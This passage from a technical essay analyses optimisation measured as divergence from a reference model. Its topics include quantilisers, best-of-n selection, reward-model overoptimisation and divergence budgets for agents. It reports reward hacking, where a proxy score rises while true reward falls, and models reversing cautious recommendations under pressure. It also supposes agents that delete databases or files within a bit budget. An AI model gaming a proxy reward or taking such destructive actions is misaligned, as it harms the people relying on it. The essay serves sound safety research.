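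Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't let the sender pick the system's goal, because specifying a goal would take more bits. Without those bits, he wrote, the sender can steer the world only toward outcomes that were already likely.

With B bits, the sender can guarantee an outcome only if its reference probability is at least 2⁻ᴮ. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to at most 1, so at most 2ᴮ of them can meet this threshold. If the program reads its goal from a further 100 random bits, starting it with one particular goal takes 1,300 bits in total.

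The limit in Wentworth's reply therefore applies to the choice among outcomes, but not to the size or harm of the resulting outcome. If the program has a single built-in goal, the sender can only choose whether to start it, and starting it might be a disaster. Avoiding harm can take more bits than causing it. If the system picks its goal at random, and only one goal in a million would have an acceptable result, the 1,200 bits that start the system make a disaster almost certain. Choosing an acceptable goal takes about 20 more bits.

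Many bits can also have trivial consequences. In a discussion of language models, one participant imagined asking a model to simulate a place where rainy and sunny days alternate. If each day is equally likely to be rainy or sunny, a particular 30-day pattern has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, but the weather on each day is ordinary.

Another reader thought that language models refuted the spirit of Wentworth's conjecture about observed bits. A model that has only learned to predict text is not a very good assistant, but a little steering makes it one. The reader argued that the model already had a small but not negligible probability of acting as a good assistant, so in a sense the optimisation was already there, though this sense would be hard to capture mathematically.

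Using two references captures part of it. Let U be random typing, Q the model before steering and P the assistant. Then

D(P‖U) = D(P‖Q) + Σ P log₂(Q/U)

Suppose a reply has 1,000 characters from a set of 64, so random typing has 6,000 bits of entropy, and the assistant's replies have 1,000 bits. The assistant is then 5,000 bits away from random typing. If one in a million of the unsteered model's texts would pass as an assistant's reply, and steering keeps only those, then steering accounts for 20 of the 5,000 bits and the unsteered model already accounted for the other 4,980.

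### Later optimisers in the chain

In the server example, nearly all the work happens after the sender has finished. ACrackedPot, the reader who suggested the number-dividing machine, also described three cases involving ZIP compression, which shrinks files without losing data. In each case, a first program handles a file, other processes follow, and an effective compressor runs at the end.

In the first case, the first program is a compressor that achieves nothing. The file shrinks later, but it would have shrunk anyway, so the first program has zero bits of effect at every stage.

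In the second case, the first program copies the file's contents twenty times. The compressor then removes almost all the repetition, so a large difference near the first program becomes a small one at the end. When tgbrooks objected that KL divergence doesn't measure file size, ACrackedPot answered that the sizes were an analogy, and suggested counting −N bits after the first program and 0 after the compressor. Going from −N to 0 would be an increase, contrary to the chain theorem, but a KL divergence can't be negative. Lossless compression gives each file its own compressed version, so it only relabels the files and leaves the divergence unchanged, whatever happens to their length.

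In the third case, the first program deletes junk data before the compressor runs. Suppose half of all files arrive with 8,000 bits of random junk, which no compressor can shorten. Deleting the junk makes every clean file twice as likely, so the program has 1 bit of effect, both before and after compression. It also makes the average compressed file 4,000 bits shorter. Twice as much junk would raise the saving to 8,000 bits, but the effect would still be 1 bit.

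ACrackedPot concluded that two optimisers can create optimisation that doesn't strictly belong to either. This is right if the reference includes neither of them. Suppose a safe opens only if two people each enter the right code, and under the reference each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. The safe then opens with probability 2⁻²⁰. If only one person knows their code, the probability rises to 2⁻¹⁰, an effect of about 0.008 bits on the safe. If both know their codes, the effect is 20 bits, far more than the sum of their separate effects. The chain theorem still holds, because each person has 10 bits of effect on their own keypad. If the reference already includes the second person's knowledge, the first person has an effect of 10 bits on the safe.

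### How much value a bit can buy

If outcomes have numerical values, such as money or kilograms of tomatoes, how far a given number of bits can raise the average value depends on how common extreme values are under the reference.

Let V be the value, μ its average under the reference Q, and D the divergence of the optimised distribution P from Q, in nats. V is sub-Gaussian if, for every number λ,

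E_Q[ e^(λ(V − μ)) ] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2)

This means, roughly, that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². (For a value that isn't normally distributed, σ² may have to be larger than the actual variance.) The average gain then has a limit:

E_P[V] − E_Q[V] ≤ √(2σ²D)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, takes this bound from a textbook on concentration inequalities. The derivation is short:

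1. For any positive λ, let R(x) = Q(x) e^(λ(V(x) − μ)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Then D(P‖R) = D − λ(E_P[V] − μ) + ln Z.
3. The left-hand side can't be negative, and ln Z is at most λ²σ²/2, so the gain is at most D/λ + λσ²/2.
4. This is smallest when λ = √(2D)/σ, which gives √(2σ²D).

Suppose a gardener's tomato harvest is normally distributed, with an average of 100 kilograms and a standard deviation of 10. An optimiser with 10 bits can raise the average by at most 37 kilograms. Doubling that gain takes 40 bits. Guaranteeing a harvest in the top 1 in 1,024 also takes 10 bits, and raises the average by 34 kilograms.

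The optimiser can reach the limit by shifting the normal distribution upwards without changing its shape. Leon Lang had doubted that such a shift should count as optimisation, because it doesn't narrow the range of likely outcomes. But for someone who wants a larger harvest, it raises the average using the fewest bits.

Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can beat the limit, because it depends only on the reference's tails, the probabilities of its extreme values. For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the limit is

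√(2σ²D) + cD

where c is a constant that depends on the tail. Exponential distributions are an example. For one with a standard deviation of 1, c is also 1, and the formula allows a gain of 10.7 standard deviations for 10 bits. The largest gain actually possible is 9.3, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution.

### Rare outcomes of enormous value

With heavier tails than these, the limit disappears altogether. Suppose that under the reference, the value is 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻²ᵏ for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise 0. The average value is then 1. An optimiser picks one large k and raises the probability of that value to 1/k, scaling down the other probabilities to make room. This costs approximately

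(1/k) log₂( 2²ᵏ/k ) = 2 − (log₂ k)/k

bits, which is always less than 2, but it adds about 2ᵏ/k to the average. The table includes the small correction for the other probabilities.

| k | Value | Reference probability | New probability | Cost (bits) | New average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million | 1/10 | 1.53 | about 100 |
| 20 | about a million | about 1 in a trillion | 1/20 | 1.71 | about 52,000 |
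| 40 | about a trillion | about 1 in 10²⁴ | 1/40 | 1.83 | about 27 billion |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1/100 | 1.92 | about 10²⁸ |

Even fewer bits can have large consequences. Raising the probability to 1/k² instead of 1/k takes about 2/k bits, which tends to zero as k grows, while the gain of about 2ᵏ/k² still grows without limit. At k = 100, less than a fiftieth of a bit raises the average to about 10²⁶.

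The same thing happens for every heavy-tailed reference with a finite average, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Their optimiser raises the probability of exceeding some large t to c/t, where c is any gain one likes. This adds at least about c to the average, and the cost in nats is about

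(c/t) ln( 1/Q(V > t) )

Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases. For light-tailed values, they proved that a limited divergence allows only a limited gain, and that the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This also follows from the derivation above, which requires only that the average of e^(λV) be finite for some positive λ.

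Mathematicians who study risk had done the same calculation earlier, without an optimiser. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) considered an analyst who distrusts a model of future losses and calculates the highest average loss among all models within a fixed KL divergence of it. If the original model's losses follow a lognormal distribution or a power law, both heavy-tailed, the highest average loss is infinite however small the permitted divergence.

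A finite list of outcomes can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, but this does little to limit the gain if the best and worst outcomes are far apart. If they differ by R, the gain is at most R√(D/2), so a hundredth of a bit could still be worth 6% of the range. That is a large gain when the range runs from human extinction to a flourishing world.

### Limits that still work with heavy tails

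Stricter divergences can restore a limit on value. For the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (P − Q)²/Q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_P[V] − E_Q[V] = Σ (P − Q)(V − μ) ≤ √( χ² × Var_Q(V) )

This sets a limit for any reference with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed ones, but not for the 2ᵏ example, whose variance is infinite. Kruse and colleagues found that divergences of this type suit power laws if one chooses the right member of the family. Around a lognormal model, however, these divergences exclude every power law, even though an analyst may have good reason to consider one. KL divergence admits too many distributions there, so Kruse and colleagues constructed new divergences that fall between the two.

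Max-divergence works for any value that is never negative and has a finite average under the reference. If no outcome becomes more than 2ᴮ times as likely, then

E_P[V] = Σ P(x) V(x) ≤ 2ᴮ Σ Q(x) V(x) = 2ᴮ E_Q[V]

In the 2ᵏ example, an optimiser with a max-divergence of 2 bits can't raise the average above 4. The optimiser in the table's second row has a KL divergence of only 1.7 bits, but its max-divergence is 36 bits.

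The same inequality limits expected harm, which explains the appeal of quantilisers. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them for cases where a system's goal leaves out things its operators care about. The example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) is a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser picks at random from the best fraction of a reference distribution instead of choosing the best action. If it picks from the best 1 in 1,024, its max-divergence is 10 bits. If actions drawn from the reference distribution cause a crash one time in a million, the quantiliser causes one at most about one time in a thousand.

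One critic considered quantilisers a failure because they perform about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits, and MIRI's researchers had already found that approach unsatisfactory. A quantiliser can match the limited optimiser because there are at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies of up to n bits. If it picks from the best fraction 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of them, it must choose the best one or its equal. The limited optimiser can also match a quantiliser by using a pseudo-random generator to produce a numbered list of typical strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of these is good enough for the quantiliser to choose, so the optimiser can give the number of the first one in roughly n bits.

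The argument compares how well the two systems achieve their goals, but a quantiliser's safety also depends on its reference. Suppose a harmful command is 10 bits long. An optimiser limited to 10 bits of output can send it every time. A 10-bit quantiliser whose reference sends the command once in a billion times will send it at most about once in a million. The guarantee weakens if the quantiliser needs many bits to be useful, or if its reference often produces harmful actions.

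### Scores that include utility

The bounds on value keep bits and value separate. A single score that combined them would have to be unaffected by multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines a proposal of Wentworth's that turns a utility function u into a probability distribution:

P_u(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome with a code designed for P_u. The number of bits saved equals the gain in expected utility, so it changes when the utilities are rescaled. If a party is worth 1 and no party is worth 0, raising the probability of a party from a half to certainty saves half a bit. If the planner writes the same preferences as 100 and 0, the same change saves 50 bits.

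In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel published a follow-up to the article that set six formal requirements for the score. The score should change smoothly, ignore both kinds of rescaling, be zero when expected utility is unchanged, rise whenever expected utility rises, and give a random mixture of actions the average of their scores. They proved that any measure meeting all six is expected utility, measured from the default's expected utility in some choice of unit. The last requirement makes the score an average of numbers attached to individual outcomes. These averages must rank every gamble as expected utility does, so by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the numbers can differ from the utilities only in scale and zero point.

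This result doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's score, which doesn't meet some of the requirements. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Guaranteeing the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits and has an expected utility of 3. Tossing a coin between the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

One reader questioned whether a score should follow expected utility. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may bring in less money than a menial job, but it doesn't obviously take less optimisation. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. A similar disagreement concerned two adjacent buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. If the score counts all possible worlds, pressing the first button scores vastly more, though both are equally easy to press. If the default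 is to press one of the two at random, pressing the first scores only 1 bit.

The follow-up also described a measure by Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on agency, which drops the requirement about mixtures. It finds the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action did:

score = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ at least as good as the action's distribution

Here p is the default, and a second term handles actions that make things worse. The measure uses utilities only to compare distributions, so rescaling the utilities has no effect. An action that raises the probability of the party from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.74 bits.

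MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this measure interesting and "not obviously weird", but it has a weakness like the one that ruled out their own candidate. Suppose we add an outcome that is worth a billion parties but never happens, either by default or after the action. A distribution p′ that gives this outcome a probability of 4 in 10 billion matches the action's expected utility and barely differs from the default. The action's score then falls from 0.74 bits to less than a billionth of a bit.

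Swapping the two distributions, so that the measure uses D(p′‖p), prevents this, because giving any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the default makes the score infinite. For normally distributed values, the swapped score inverts the sub-Gaussian bound, so a gain of g standard deviations scores g²/2 nats. But if the values are heavy-tailed under the default, every finite gain scores zero, because making a rare enough outcome of enormous value slightly more likely can produce that gain with almost no divergence.

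## What the bounds say about trained language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further to make its replies more useful. The model's distribution before this further training is a natural reference distribution.

The trained model's divergence from the reference model is also easy to measure. One samples many replies from the trained model, divides the trained model's probability for each token by the reference model's, and sums the logarithms of these ratios over each reply. The average of these sums estimates the KL divergence. It is normally finite, because a language model gives every token some probability. The problem of the idle player returns only if the software cuts off unlikely tokens when it samples from the reference model.

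### Choosing the best of n replies

The simplest way to optimise a language model's replies doesn't change the model at all. The model writes n replies to the same prompt, and a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict what people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. The divergence of this best-of-n selection from the reference, in nats, satisfies

D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Many researchers had treated this as an exact equality. Mroueh proved that it is an upper bound even when the reward model can give several replies the same score. The proof uses the data-processing inequality twice:

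1. Let E be a random number with an exponential distribution. Some function that never decreases turns E into a score with the same distribution as the reference model's scores. Applied to the largest of n independent copies of E, the same function gives the best of n scores. The divergence between the scores is therefore at most the divergence between the largest copy and a single copy.
2. Once we know the score of the chosen reply, the selection tells us nothing more about which reply it is. The step from scores to replies is therefore the same under both distributions, so it can't increase the divergence.
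3. For any value of E, let u be the probability that a single copy falls below it. The largest of n copies is n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to take that value as a single copy is. For the largest copy, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n), which is the bound.

The bound is exact if the scores vary continuously, so ties never occur. If the reward model only passes or fails replies, and half of them pass, the best of 16 replies almost always passes. The divergence is then about 0.69 nats, while the bound is 1.84.

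The sub-Gaussian bound turns each divergence into a cap on the average score. The last column below gives the actual gain when scores are normally distributed.

| Replies | Divergence, at most (nats) | Cap on the gain (standard deviations) | Actual gain for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
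| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

Best-of-n selection therefore comes within about a tenth of the most that any method could achieve with the same divergence. Its max-divergence is also small, because the ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n. Choosing the best of 16 replies, for example, can't make any reply, or any later consequence of it, more than 16 times as likely.

### When the true reward falls

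The cap applies to any score, including people's real preferences, but a reward model only approximates those. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens to the true reward as optimisation against an approximate one increases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies.

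At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Beyond a certain divergence the gold score fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's change from its starting value followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. According to this formula, the gold score peaks when d is α/2β and is back to its starting value when d is α/β, which is four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4.

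The sub-Gaussian bound allows both the rise and the fall. It applies to a score and to its negative, so if the gold scores are sub-Gaussian, 10 nats can lower their average by as much as 4.5 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the fall in the gold score on replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers. Simple noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score instead of falling.

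They also warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, because much of the change it makes has nothing to do with the reward. Even with a single method, an amount of divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models coincided with severe over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Methods that train without a separate reward model also get worse at higher divergences, according to a survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

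### How much divergence the data can support

More comparisons gave better gold scores in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of all replies relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the average gain is at most

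σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the sub-Gaussian bound. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data provide no information about any other reply, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best possible outcome is the highest reward among the 2pM replies, and the maximum of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln N).

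To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If each reply is relevant only to its own prompt, p is 1/1,000 and the data can support a divergence of ln 601, or 6.4 nats, for a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. Any divergence beyond that brings no benefit and may cause over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats to the divergence the data can support.

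A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains. The fit is surprisingly good, because the theory assumes that comparing two replies gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalise from one reply to another.

### What training changes

Divergence also predicts how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested its earlier abilities on unrelated benchmarks. For the same improvement on the new task, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, damaged those abilities much more than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across several tasks and models.

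In a small image-recognition experiment, divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71%. Both figures use D(original‖trained). Bits of optimisation use the reverse order, D(trained‖original), which explained almost as much of the variation in the image experiment, 93%.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, which tends to find a solution close to the original model. As with any event, the smallest change that guarantees success keeps the relative probabilities of the successful answers the same. If the original model solves a problem one time in eight, this change is 3 bits for the whole answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions,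 reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the solution that requires the smallest change, among those the model can represent. When they used the correct labels that required the smallest change for supervised training on the image task, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

No theorem guarantees this link with forgetting. A divergence measured on mathematics problems limits how much the model's answers to those problems can change, but in principle its answers to other prompts could change by any amount.

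The change is also unevenly spread along each answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, token by token, on problems from a mathematics competition. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and is therefore always finite. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and at more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

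They then let one model write an answer but replaced a few of its tokens with the other model's choices. Inserting a small fraction of tokens from the trained model gave the original model most of the improvement, and inserting a similarly small fraction from the original model removed the improvement from the trained one.

The average divergence per token can be low even when a few changes are decisive. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each diverge by 1 bit and the rest by none, the average is only 0.02 bits per token. But the total is 20 bits, enough to make certain a result that previously occurred once in a million answers.

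### From replies to decisions

If a company bases a decision only on a model's reply, the data-processing inequality implies that any limit on the divergence of the replies also applies to the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this to businesses that buy access to a model whose training they can't alter. The behavioural feasible set contains every distribution of recommendations within a divergence κ of the model's usual one.

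Suppose the model normally recommends option B with probability p₀, which is more than a half. To make option A at least as likely, the divergence must be at least

½ ln [ 1 / (4 p₀ (1 − p₀)) ]

This is 0.51 nats if p₀ is 0.9, 1.61 if it is 0.99, and 2.76 if it is 0.999.

Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while monitoring the contamination or stop to find its source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as imminent bankruptcy. The table shows the number of cases in which a model normally favoured the cautious option but pressure made it favour the other.

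| Model | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before further training | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after further training | 5 of 57 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 | 2% |

The two Llama models have the same architecture, so their results are good evidence that further training made the recommendations harder to reverse. They are weaker evidence for a fixed budget κ. Developers often penalise divergence between a new model and an old one on the same prompt, but this penalty doesn't limit the divergence between one model's answers to two different prompts, which is what Park's budget concerns. A prompt that told the model to answer "A" might produce far more divergence than news of a bankruptcy does.

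Park treats the model's budget, κ, as something that can't be observed directly, but the results give some lower limits for it. GPT-5 mini chose the cautious option in every neutral trial, so Park estimates that a reversal needed at least 0.66 nats. In the 15 cases where the model did reverse, κ must have been at least that large. The cases where it didn't reverse are less informative, because the pressure may just have been too weak.

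### How much an objective has to specify

The bounds so far limit an optimiser's effect from above. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound on how much information an objective must contain for it to be safe to optimise. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how they came about. A designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximate version of them, and the agent then finds whichever policy achieves the highest approximate score. The bound is

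I(true objective; specified objective) ≥ (1/a) × d(v‖b)

Here v is the lowest acceptable average value, b is slightly more than the average value from optimising an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences, and d is the binary KL divergence. The term a is the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about, which is the probability that an agent that knows its environment could produce that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

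A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others, and has one of 1/a labels. The environment picks a label at random, and the agent can reach only outcomes with that label. The designer doesn't know which label will be picked, so the specified objective has to rank a safe outcome highest among the outcomes with each label. By the data-processing inequality, raising the chance of safety from b to v for one label takes at least d(v‖b) bits of information about which of its outcomes are safe. The labels are independent, so the total for all 1/a labels is at least d(v‖b)/a bits.

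If one outcome in a million is safe, *a* is also one in a million, and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, then *d* is about 17.5 bits and the objective must carry 17.5 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most 1 bit, so the designer would need at least 17.5 million comparisons, which is 58 times as many as in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

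- The agent knows its environment completely and finds the best policy for its objective.
- The designer can't correct the objective after the agent starts learning about the environment.
- Good outcomes are no easier to bring about than bad ones.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, however similar.

Marklund and colleagues relax the last assumption by grouping outcomes into categories, each with a single value. The requirement then depends on how often the agent can reach some member of a category. If it could reach one category half the time, the requirement in the example would fall from 17.5 million bits to as little as 35. They argue that grouping is unlikely to lower the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for small variations of one plan, but less so for a broad category such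 as "the power grid keeps working", which an agent could achieve in many unrelated ways.

They also discuss an agent that maintains a company's software. They estimate that describing one complete future for this agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such futures. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. If one future in a million is safe, choosing a safe one takes about 20 bits, even if each description fills a terabyte. Their estimate is right only if safe futures are almost unimaginably rare among those the agent could bring about.

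Another theorem covers agents whose divergence from a reference policy is limited. The reference policy picks at random among the policies that would be best for someone who knew nothing about the environment or the true objective. Suppose that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others. Then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is an objective carrying at most that many bits that does better than the reference policy when optimised at the right strength. This agrees with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The theorem proves that a good combination of objective and strength exists, but it does not show how to find one or how large the improvement would be.

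### A budget for a long-running agent

Language models increasingly work as agents that run programs and read the results over many steps. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task, and its average divergence from the reference, the model before further training, is 0.1 bits per token. The many-step bound, which also covers what the agent reads, then limits the optimisation of any outcome to 10,000 bits. An outcome that the agent makes certain must therefore have had a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ under the reference, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰.

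This limit rules out almost nothing. Making a one-in-a-trillion event certain takes only 40 bits, so the agent could guarantee 250 such independent events within it. A single 100-character command could be enough to delete a database, and the agent could type 16 particular commands of that length even if the reference model were no more likely to produce them than someone typing at random on a 64-key keyboard.

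Much of the 10,000 bits may reflect matters of style that don't affect the outcome, such as a preference for shorter sentences. But the total doesn't show how much reflects style and how much reflects the choice of commands.

A budget constrains an agent only if it is smaller than the number of bits the agent could use. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) describes the best policy within a given divergence of a reference Q. This policy weights the reference exponentially by utility, like the distribution R in the derivation of the sub-Gaussian bound, and concentrates on the best action as the budget grows. If there is a single best action a, always choosing it takes −log₂ Q(a) bits, and a larger budget changes nothing further. A limit of 10,000 bits therefore constrains the agent only if the reference would choose the best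 action less than once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

Suppose a disaster would happen once in a trillion runs under the reference. The table shows the largest budget for a whole run that guarantees the disaster's probability stays at or below a given level.

| Highest acceptable probability | KL budget (bits) | KL budget per token over 100,000 tokens (bits) | Max-divergence budget (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
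| 1 in 2 | 18.9 | 0.00019 | 38.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 0.0000032 | 33.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000018 | 0.00000000018 | 19.9 |

Keeping the risk below 1% by limiting KL divergence alone would require an average divergence per token about 30,000 times smaller than 0.1 bits, which would leave almost no room for useful training. A limit on max-divergence, which also covers rare events, leaves much more room.

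Budgets this small are realistic when an optimiser makes few choices. If an agent plans 16 complete runs and a reward model picks one for it to carry out, the max-divergence is at most 4 bits. The one-in-a-trillion disaster then has a probability of at most 16 in a trillion. If the reward model instead picks the best of 16 options at each of 1,000 steps, the limit rises to 4,000 bits, which gives no useful protection.

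The 16 plans must also have no effects before the reward model selects one, since an agent that carried out all 16 could cause the disaster in a run that the reward model later rejected. As with a quantiliser, the protection depends on how safe the reference is, which here is the original model. If that model would delete important files in one run out of 50, at least one of the 16 plans would do so about 28% of the time, and a reward model that scored such plans highest would select one.
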